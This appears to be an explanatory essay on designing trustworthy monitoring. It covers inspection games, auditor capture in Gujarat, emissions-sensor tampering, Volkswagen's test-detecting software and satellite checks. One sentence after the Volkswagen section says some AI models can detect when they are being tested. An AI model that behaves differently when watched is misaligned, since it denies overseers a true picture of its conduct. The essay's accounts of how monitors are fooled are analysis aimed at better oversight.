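# Trustworthy monitoring: how to verify compliance while limiting the power of those who monitor

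## What monitoring has to do, and the two ways it fails

Monitoring means gathering evidence on whether someone is following a rule. Environmental agencies monitor factories, tax offices monitor taxpayers, transport companies check passengers' tickets, and international inspectors visit states that have promised not to build nuclear or chemical weapons. The same problem now arises with companies that develop artificial intelligence. The people in these different settings face much the same incentives, and a simple case can show most of these incentives.

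If a factory may release only a limited amount of sulphur dioxide from its chimney, the factory is the *monitored party*. The *principal* is the authority on whose behalf someone checks the factory, in this case the public, acting through an environment ministry. The *monitor* gathers the evidence, and could be a government inspector, a private auditing firm or a sensor inside the chimney. *Verification* is judging from that evidence whether the factory kept to its limit.

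The ministry hires a monitor because it can't watch the chimney itself. For the same reason, it can't easily see whether the monitor is doing the job honestly.

Monitoring can fail in two ways. The first is that violations go undetected. The instrument may be poor, or the factory may evade it, for example by running its filters only while the inspector is there. Or the monitor may have come to serve the factory, through bribes, friendship or the hope of a job there, which is known as *capture*. The second is *misuse of monitoring*, in which someone uses the access or the data for a purpose outside the mandate. An inspector might threaten a clean factory with a bad report unless the owner pays, or copy the production process for a competitor. A minister might send inspectors every week to a plant that belongs to a political opponent. Misuse can also develop through *function creep*, a gradual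 shift from the approved purpose to others that nobody intended at the start, as when managers begin using the chimney camera to see who attends union meetings in the yard.

### How curing one failure feeds the other

A factory's payment to an inspector can be an example of either failure. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) define bribery as a payment to an inspector for misreporting in the monitored party's favour, and extortion as a payment the inspector gets by threatening to misreport against that party. They call it framing when the victim refuses to pay and the inspector files the false report anyway.

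Rewarding inspectors for the violations they report discourages bribery but can encourage false accusations. A police officer who earns something for each drunk driver has less reason to take the driver's money, but one who is paid for each driver who runs a red light can accuse someone who stopped. The risk depends on how easily evidence can be forged. An officer can lose a blood sample, or easily swap it with the driver's help, but will struggle to fake one alone. In a model of a firm's owner, a supervisor and a worker, Khalil and colleagues find that when the supervisor and worker can forge evidence together, the owner may do best to tolerate some bribery but should never tolerate extortion. A bribe works as a crude fine on the violator, whereas extortion takes money from people who complied and so removes their reason to comply. This tolerance of bribery should not be applied directly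 to pollution inspection, where a bribe also leaves the neighbours breathing the smoke.

Field evidence shows that rewarding tax collectors for results can raise both revenue and bribes. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) describes an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that randomly assigned property tax teams to performance pay, which gave each team on average 30% of what it collected above a benchmark. After two years, revenue in those areas was roughly 10% (9.4 log points) higher than in the control areas. Most of the gain came from a small number of properties that collectors had newly assessed at their true value. Most other owners paid no more tax, but they reported that the usual bribe had risen by about 32%. Not all of that was extortion, since the typical property was undertaxed and many owners were presumably buying a discount, but the scheme still gave collectors more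 bargaining power over everyone. Better incentives don't always have this effect. As Khan and colleagues note, an earlier experiment in Gujarat, India, made auditors more independent and got more honest reports.

The Philippines recently cut back its monitoring in response to reported abuse by the monitors. In November 2025 the government suspended field tax audits amid reports of harassment and extortion, with exemptions for urgent cases such as active criminal investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Philippines Suspends Tax Audits Due to Extortion Claims* (2025). *Statement of Finance Secretary Frederick D. Go* (Go and Mendoza, 2025) announced the order, which also stopped officials from issuing the letters that authorise an audit. KPMG's *BIR ends audit freeze* (2026) describes how audits resumed on 27 January 2026 under new rules against abuse of audit authority, including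 a framework to stop audits from overlapping. The suspension kept auditors from opening new audits to extort taxpayers, but for two months it also left tax cheats outside the exempted cases with little to fear from a new field audit.

### The inspection game

The standard starting point for deciding how much inspection is enough is *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968). It assumes that people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and resources on something else. The chance of punishment and its size together deter them. For someone indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain $100 fine. Catching people is expensive, so Becker also asks how many offences a society should permit, and the answer is usually more than zero.

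In Becker's model, a would-be offender faces fixed odds of getting caught, but in reality someone chooses those odds and responds to incentives too. Game theorists began to model both sides together in the 1960s, for arms control. They have since applied these models, called *inspection games*, to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

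In the basic version, switching off the filters saves the factory g = 100 if no inspector comes. If one comes, the factory pays F = 400 and keeps none of the saving. A visit costs the monitor c = 20 and prevents harm of L = 200 if the factory is violating.

| | Factory complies | Factory violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | factory 0, monitor −20 | factory −400, monitor −20 |
| **No visit** | factory 0, monitor 0 | factory +100, monitor −200 |

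Start with the factory. If the chance of a visit is p, violating brings (1 − p)g − pF on average, and complying brings zero. The two are equal when

p = g / (g + F) = 100 / 500 = 20%.

Violating is worth the risk only if inspectors visit less than 20% of the time. This assumes that a visit always catches a violation. If inspectors catch only half of violations, they have to visit 40% of the time to have the same effect, so worse instruments require more visits.

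The formula varies slightly by setting. For ticket checks on public transport, the break-even rate is the fare divided by the fine, and *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that the actual figures for Munich came close to it.

Now the monitor. If a share q of factories violates, a visit prevents harm of qL on average, and it is worth making only if that exceeds c. The break-even violation rate is

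q = c / L = 20 / 200 = 10%.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If all factories complied, the monitor would stop visiting, the factories would start violating, and the visits would resume. In the only stable outcome, inspectors visit 20% of the time and factories violate 10% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

The formula for the violation rate does not include the fine F. Raising the fine from 400 to 900 halves the required inspection rate to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 10%. Factories become more cautious at first, but inspections are then no longer worth their cost, so the monitor inspects less and violations return to their previous level. Tsebelis (1990) concluded more generally that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty has no effect on crime at equilibrium.

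People don't behave quite as this result implies. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs using findings from empirical studies and concluded that severity may matter after all. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version in which they could steal from each other's accounts while others paid to inspect them. When the fine rose from 6 points to 25, inspections should in theory have dropped from 83% to 20% and theft should have stayed at 50%. Instead, both fell, and theft responded more strongly than inspection did.

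*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), a newer experiment with 675 participants, points the same way on offending but against the theory on inspection. One player could take money meant for charity, while another, the enforcer, chose the odds of detection. When a person had set the fine, enforcers monitored *more* at higher fines. Potential takers didn't expect this (their average estimate of the odds hardly changed with the fine), but higher fines still reduced taking.

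So the claim that fines never reduce violations looks wrong about people, at least in the laboratory. The argument about monitors is harder to dismiss. An agency that has to justify each inspection by what it finds will be under pressure to cut inspections once they start to work. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the fines would bring in nothing.

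### Committing to a rate in advance

The monitor can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. If the ministry credibly promises to visit 21% of the time, violating loses a factory money on average, so factories comply. The promise reduces the monitor's average loss per factory from 20, whether in visit costs or in harm, to about 4, all of it visit costs. Higher fines also become useful again, because at F = 900 a promise to visit just over 10% of the time is enough.

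The hard part is keeping the promise, because nearly every visit now finds nothing and looks like a waste of money at the time. *Commitment versus Flexibility* observes that a commitment to strict, uniform enforcement deters polluters but also means more enforcement than the individual cases call for. Someone has to defend the inspection budget to people who reasonably question its value.

Commitment also has a limit when the factory can count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies a monitor with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. With one visit in twelve months, and a penalty as large as the gain, the formula gives a 1-in-13 chance of a visit in each month from January to November and a 2-in-13 chance in December. If the monitor commits to those probabilities, the factory complies until the visit, but afterwards it can break the rules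 without risk of inspection until the new year.

### What inspection costs the honest

Real inspections stop production lines, take up staff time and expose trade secrets, and sometimes they end in a false accusation. The table above leaves out these harms and shows no loss for a factory that complies. They matter a great deal because most inspections fall on parties that have done nothing wrong. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* says that in practice the inspected side behaves legally "in the vast majority of cases".

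Let each visit cost a compliant factory h, and let F stand for everything that a caught violator loses. Compliance now brings −ph where it used to bring zero, and the break-even inspection rate rises to

p = g / (g + F − h).

With h = 50, the rate is 100/450, or about 22%. With h = 300, it is 50%. If h is as large as F, the rate reaches 100%, because a visit hurts the factory just as much when it is innocent, and random checks give it no reason to comply unless inspectors visit every time. Avenhaus finds a similar effect for false alarms, which shrink the advantage of behaving legally. Extortion can raise h as high as F, since an inspector who can credibly threaten a false report can demand nearly the whole fine from anyone.

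Suppose the factory can choose whether to accept monitoring, perhaps in return for a certificate worth 8 to it in each period. At h = 50, the visits cost it about 11 per period, so even an honest factory refuses. Raising the fine to 900 lowers the inspection rate to about 10.5% and the cost of visits to about 5 per period, so an honest factory accepts. But this only works if the factory trusts the inspector. The higher fine also raises the sum that a corrupt inspector can extort, which gives a factory that expects extortion more reason to refuse.

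Under domestic law a factory usually has no such choice, though its owners can lobby against the law or move the plant. A state can decline to sign a treaty, and for a state h may include military secrets that a rival could use in a war. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt, because honest parties also refuse monitoring when they expect the monitor to do them more harm than the agreement does them good.

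### Questions to ask of any system

The game treats the monitor as one person with one set of costs, so it leaves out most of what makes real monitoring good or bad. In practice, different people do different parts of the job, and each of them is worth asking about.

1. **Who measures?** A factory that reads its own meter can shade the numbers. An outsider who reads it needs access to the site, and can abuse that access.
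2. **Who picks the targets?** If the choice is predictable, violators can prepare for it. If an official has a free hand, the official can go after enemies and spare friends.
3. **Who pays the monitor, and for what?** The Punjab tax teams responded to their bonus in more ways than the government wanted.
4. **Who sees the data?** The ministry may need a single answer about sulphur dioxide, while the inspector comes away knowing the factory's customers, methods and staff.
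5. **Who checks the monitor?** One method is the *backcheck*, in which someone independent repeats a measurement to see whether the monitor reported it truthfully.
6. **Who acts on the findings?** A fine of 400 deters a factory only if somebody is willing to collect it, including from a factory with powerful owners.

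## Measuring the activity directly: pollution sensors and tampering

A sensor in a factory's chimney takes readings day and night, which defeats the simplest trick, running the filters only during inspections. The sensor can't be bribed, but people have to install it, calibrate it and pass on its readings, and those people often work for the factory.

### From the chimney to the regulator's record

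The standard device is a *continuous emissions monitoring system*. It is a chain of instruments, and a false number can enter at every link.

The first part is a probe, a tube that draws gas out of the chimney through a filter and a heated line. The heat keeps water from condensing and dissolving the sulphur dioxide. Someone can cheat without touching any electronics by making a small leak in the line, which lets in clean air and dilutes the sample.

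The gas then reaches an analyser. A common type for sulphur dioxide shines ultraviolet light on the gas and measures how strongly it glows. A separate instrument measures how fast the gas moves up the chimney, which is combined with the concentration to calculate the weight of pollution released. At 200 parts per million and a flow of one million cubic metres an hour, the factory releases about 530 kg of sulphur dioxide every hour. Lowering either reading by 10% would lower the calculated total by 10%.

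Analysers drift, so each day the operator feeds them a gas of known concentration and checks the readings. This check depends on the gas cylinder being labelled accurately. If the cylinder holds 250 parts per million and the label says 200, the operator will set the analyser to read a fifth too low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore runs a programme of periodic audits for the companies that sell these gases (EPA, 2023).

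Testing a monitor with bottled gas may not reveal a badly placed probe or a wrong flow reading. US rules therefore also require a *relative accuracy test audit*, in which a crew puts its own instruments into the same chimney and compares the two sets of readings. The weakness of this backcheck is that it happens only once or twice a year, and the plant's operators know when.

Next, a computer on site uses coefficients to turn the signals into hourly figures. Anyone who lowers the flow coefficient lowers every tonnage figure the plant reports, yet the gas calibration still comes out right. The US rules, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, require the operator to record any such change and explain it in writing, but this only helps if somebody compares the record with the coefficients in the computer.

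Finally, the plant sends its file to the regulator. EPA's software runs thousands of checks for arithmetic errors, missing test results and inconsistent entries, though a careful forger could pass them all. A simpler way to cheat is to send no data for the worst hours. But under the US rules for power plants, long gaps are filled with deliberately high values, so a plant that repeatedly leaves out data makes its own record worse.

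China's rules give a good idea of how people try to tamper with pollution monitoring. *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (Envirotech Online, 2026) describes a national regulation that took effect on 1 January 2026 and bans, among other things, swapping samples, moving the sampling point without permission and altering the equipment's parameters. Where the rules call for it, firms must also install video cameras at major monitoring points, with a feed to the authorities. *Ministry names companies accused of falsifying pollution data* (Li, 2023) reports that the firms the environment ministry named that year included a carpet maker in Tianjin suspected of tampering with automatic readings.

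It is harder to say how common tampering is. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared chimney monitors with satellite readings after a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect in July 2014. The chimney monitors showed a fall of 13.9%, about twice the fall in the satellite data. Some of the gap may not be due to tampering, because a satellite picks up all the sulphur dioxide over an area, including emissions from other sources.

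### What automation revealed in China

Other stations measure the air of a whole city, where the local government often has something to hide. Chinese mayors need to meet pollution targets to win promotion, and the central government suspected that local officials were tampering with the readings. It responded by automating the stations, city by city.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution before and after a new automatic monitoring system started. There is no reason for a city's air to get dirtier on the exact day the system starts, so a jump in the reported figure on that day must come from the reporting. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. If the automatic readings are right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution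 (35 of every 135 units).

The jump alone doesn't show whether officials lied or had poor equipment. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities with dirtier air, where officials had more to hide, but also in poorer cities, which may have had worse instruments. Either way, the old figures probably hurt people. Residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, so some had presumably gone without protection they would have wanted.

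Automation also left open who should control the machines. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) studied 177 smaller Chinese cities that received their first stations in 2015. Several local governments tried to manipulate the new data too, and the central government responded by giving outside firms control of the stations. After that, the readings matched satellite data more closely. However, cities can also try to capture those firms, a problem that *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines.

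### Clean air on the days that count

Accurate instruments still give a false picture if they are off when pollution is high. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. An air monitor on the roof of a nearby firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

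Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether the Jersey City monitor tended to miss readings on days with bad air. US states run their own air monitors and face expensive obligations if an area fails the national standard. Many of the same agencies also forecast air quality and issue public alerts, which show when officials expected bad air. The Jersey City monitor normally delivered about 88% of its scheduled readings, but on alert days that share fell by 28 percentage points.

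They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they repeated each test with randomly chosen fake alert dates to see how often a drop that large appeared anyway. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already failing the standard were 64% more likely to look suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

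EPA staff suggested that agencies may simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance, to prepare for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would still have made the monitors miss the peaks. The statistics can't prove intent, but the record understates pollution either way. The rules also do little to discourage such gaps. A monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the regulator ignores the missing days, whereas the power plant rules would fill a long gap with a high number.

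Polluters can evade a monitor without tampering with it if they know when it is off. Measuring fine particles has mostly meant sending a technician to collect a filter, so EPA let many sites measure only one day in six, and it published the schedule of measurement days. EPA estimated in 1993 that measuring every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, against $41,000 for daily measurement. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on measured and unmeasured days, and found 1.6% less particle pollution on measured days.

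The gap varied widely around that small average. It was over 7% where a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero where its air had recently been good. It disappeared when a monitor was retired, and Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning on a measured day, so part of the effect may come from local governments asking residents to pollute less on those days.

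The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later ran its own analysis. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that around sites that measured one day in three, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. The result was inconclusive for sites that measured one day in six, the kind Zou studied. Around sites that measured daily, pollution was about 4% higher when the monitor was offline. Those gaps are not on any published calendar, so it is hard to see how polluters could plan around them. Some agencies may be switching monitors off when the air is bad, or bad air and breakdowns may coincide for some other reason.

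EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support these findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the inspectors. Industry representatives had told the agency that planning production around the calendar wouldn't be worthwhile. The air office agreed to stop publishing the calendar anyway, and completed the change in December 2024.

Live data may be even more useful to a polluter than a monitoring calendar. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from the state's monitors every five minutes. According to a press report that the EPA Office of Inspector General cites, the company allegedly used them to change its emission patterns so that a nearby monitor detected less pollution. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from one of the company's plants after receiving an allegation of this kind.

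Location can be exploited in the same way as timing. A station on a river detects only pollution from upstream. In 2003 China began to judge local officials by the readings from such stations, and the officials tightened regulation of the firms just upstream. Those firms emitted 57% less than firms just downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, which summarises research by Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and colleagues. A gap in productivity between the two groups appeared only after the government announced the targets.

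China's air stations had a better result, even though officials again concentrated on what the stations could detect. Axbard and Deng find that the chance of enforcement rose by 60% for firms within 10 km of a new station, compared with firms farther away in the same city. But satellite data show that citywide pollution also fell, by about 3% for each additional station.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

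Before selling a car in the US, a manufacturer has to show in a laboratory test that the car meets the emission limits. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed the engine computers of its diesel cars to detect this test, without tampering with the laboratories' instruments.

In its September 2015 notice of violation, EPA listed the clues the software used to detect a test, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car tested on rollers can run for many minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the code and found that it compared the distance covered over time with stored curves for the official tests. If the pattern matched, the car ran its full pollution controls. Otherwise it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen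 oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed this more or less by accident. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in normal driving, using portable instruments carried in the car and connected to the exhaust pipe. Thompson and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. A third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at California's air regulator.

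Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Californian officials tested updated cars and again found high emissions. They and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

The road measurements worked because the software could not recognise them as a test. Software that recognises tests has become a problem again, because some AI models can detect when they are being tested.

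### Checking from orbit

Satellites give the same independence on a larger scale, since no factory can move the probe or mislabel the gas, but their measurements are much coarser. The data that Zou used give one value for each 10 by 10 km square, for the whole column of air above it, at about 10:30 in the morning. They can show that a district is dirtier on unmeasured days, but can't identify the factory responsible. The satellite measurements also depend on sunlight, so they miss emissions at night, when some polluters emit more, according to other research that Zou cites.

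Regulators can still use satellites to decide where to send inspectors. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that China's environment ministry made nearly 40% fewer on-site checks in 2025 and found problems at a higher rate. Officials credit satellites, AI and data analysis, although this is the ministry's own account of its performance.

Satellites can often trace a methane leak to a single site. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a free warning service, the Methane Alert and Response System, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in a guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Wide-view satellites first find regions with a lot of methane, or very large plumes of more than 10,000 kg an hour. Sharper ones, with pixels about 30 metres across, then locate the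 source. Software scans the images, at least two experts review each detection, and an alert usually goes out one to seven days after the satellite passes.

Current satellites can detect a leak at a single facility only if it releases at least about 100 kg an hour. Cloud, snow, mountains, high latitudes and open sea make detection harder. But UNEP works from public images and published methods, so a government that distrusts an alert can ask someone else to check it.

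### Measurement without consequences

A methane alert carries no penalty, and most recipients don't reply. The IEA counted responses to only about 12% of alerts in 2025, and UNEP (2026) put the share at 13% in June 2026, with a target of 80% by 2030. A response means only that someone sent back information about the leak, which may not have stopped.

Countries that have named an official to receive the alerts respond to alerts about nearly a third of sources, compared with 2% for the 14 countries that have received alerts without naming anyone. Naming an official probably helps, but the governments that did so may already have meant to act.

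Some alerts do lead to repairs, including one that ended a decades-old leak in Algeria. By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts by June. One source can trigger several alerts, so these figures don't give a success rate, but 46 sources is still not many.

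China's air pollution monitoring stations seem to have worked because mayors' careers depended on the readings. Chinese mayors above a certain age have little chance of promotion. Axbard and Deng compared mayors above and below that age, and their evidence suggests that new stations were effective only under mayors who still had a chance of promotion.

An experiment in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested the effect of consequences more directly. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, worked with the state's pollution board and 317 plants, many of them in the textile industry. All the plants had to install continuous particulate monitors. A randomly chosen half stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in the chimney and left the board with blunt penalties such as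 closing a plant.

The other half joined a market in which the board capped their total emissions and issued permits to match. Each plant needed enough permits to cover every kilogram that its monitor recorded. Plants could buy and sell permits, and a plant that fell short lost part of a deposit.

Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas compliance with the standards under the old rules was 66%. The plants in the market also emitted 20–30% less than the others, and the researchers estimate that the market cut the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by 11%. The experiment shows that plants with monitors already in place could still cut emissions substantially, and did so once higher readings cost them money. It can't show what monitors achieve on their own, because both groups had them.

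Under the old rules, a plant had little reason to falsify its readings because they rarely had consequences. Once it had to pay for each recorded kilogram in the market, it saved money whenever its monitor read low. A regulator that starts charging for emissions therefore needs to check the probes, gas cylinders and coefficients more often.

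## Auditors: who chooses, pays and checks them

Regulators rarely have enough inspectors to visit every plant, so many require firms to hire a private auditor. The auditor reports to the regulator, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor. Company accounts, credit ratings and carbon offsets work in much the same way, and the question of who should pay auditors now also arises for AI companies.

An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency attracts new ones. Taking samples also costs more than inventing numbers. Competition between auditors can therefore push them towards cheap, false reports instead of better service.

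The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by ordering polluting plants to get outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Auditors visited each plant three times a year, sampled its air and water emissions and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

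The board, the plants and the auditors all doubted that the results were reliable. Plants paid a suspiciously low average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently sold reports for 10,000 to 15,000. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives", as Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

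### The Gujarat experiment

By then the board was already testing a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other half went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

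1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **A flat fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, which covered the cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
3. **Backchecks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, typically ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
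4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. For sulphur dioxide the standard deviation was 108 parts per million, so an auditor who reported 38, just under the limit of 40, when the backcheck found 92 would score −0.5 for that pollutant. The auditor's final score was the average over nine pollutants.

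Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. That made it possible to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants. For particulates, auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. The auditors' numbers also bunched just under the limit:

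| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks at plants under the old rules also found more *very low* readings than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors made up numbers even for clean plants instead of measuring.

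Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, while backchecks found 56% within them. The finding that 29% of audits falsely reported compliance comes from this gap of 29 percentage points. Under the new rules, the gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about 5 points.

Advance notice of audits could explain only a little of the gap. Plants could run their filters on the day of an audit, so an honest auditor might record clean air that a surprise visit would not find. But plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates, and there the gap nearly closed. Better auditors can't explain the improvement either, because the 15 audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the second year reported higher pollution where the new rules applied.

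About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

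The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The plants that cut pollution were the dirtiest, and many were presumably still breaking the law afterwards. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

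The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although those plants had a record of violations and the high readings were probably real. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and better auditors would not solve that problem.

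### Four changes at once

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Every treated plant got random assignment, the flat fee and the backchecks. Testing the parts separately would have required splitting the 473 plants into several groups, each too small to give useful estimates.

Each part might fail without the others. If the pool paid a flat fee but plants still chose their auditors, they would choose lenient ones. If the board assigned auditors at random but paid only 24,000 rupees, most auditors couldn't afford to take the samples. A high fee without backchecks would let an auditor keep the extra money and write the same report as before.

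The accuracy bonus started later than the other three parts. In the season it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, even with the other parts already in place. The timing fits well, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because something else might have changed that season.

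The generous fee may have worked because auditors feared losing it. Becker and Stigler argued in 1974 that higher pay makes enforcers less corrupt if someone supervises them, an idea related to the *efficiency wage* in economics. An enforcer who earns more than other jobs would pay has something to lose by getting caught. If p is the chance of getting caught and S is the future income at stake, a dishonest report costs the enforcer pS on average, so a bribe smaller than pS isn't worth taking.

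An audit team in Gujarat that audits 15 plants a year, the legal maximum, and makes a profit of 5,000 rupees on each would earn 75,000 rupees a year. If a false report carries a 20% chance of losing a year's work, the expected loss is 15,000 rupees, and a plant willing to pay more than that can still buy a clean report. With five years of work at stake, the plant would have to pay more than 75,000 rupees. But if nobody checks the reports, a false one carries no risk of losing work, so the expected loss is zero however well the team is paid.

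This version of the Gujarat case is generous, because the experiment set no such penalty and lasted only two years. But the general point has some support. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

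The board's leadership approved a reformed scheme in 2012. Because a court had ordered the original audits, the change also needed the court's approval, which came only in 2015. The new guidelines required both random assignment and checks on the auditors' work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment.

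Since March 2015 a computer system has randomly matched auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the Gujarat Pollution Control Board can choose the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The board still used this method in April 2020, when it postponed that year's draw because of the pandemic, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). The plants pay the auditors, but the fee is fixed.

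The on-site backchecks had not happened by 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie could not get an official to explain why, but suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. A former board official said only that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. The changes the board approved did not include the accuracy bonus, but there may be a weaker substitute. ATIRA, one of the state's recognised auditors, says the number of clients the board assigns to an auditor depends partly on quality and integrity.

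So Gujarat kept the parts that a computer could run and dropped the part that required people to visit plants. Nobody has shown that random assignment and a fixed fee are enough on their own.

A later review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), is not encouraging. It examined reports on 26 large industrial units for 2017–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says that auditors' chimney readings didn't match the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size of the mismatch or say which figures were wrong, and the sample included power stations and refineries, which are quite different from the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment. Still, backchecks exist to investigate such mismatches, and the board was short of people to do them. In 2018 the state cut the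 board's posts from 728 to 505, even though the number of industries it supervised more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

Other states studied Gujarat's scheme but did not change their own rules. In 2025 the national government introduced nationwide Environment Audit Rules, partly because nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that auditors may not have any other relationship with a firm they audit. A summary of the rules on the blog dramarnathgiri (2025) also mentions random assignment. However, firms may still hire auditors to verify the firms' compliance reports, and the rules leave payment to future guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for failing to correct the auditors' incentives.

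### Tirole's model of collusion

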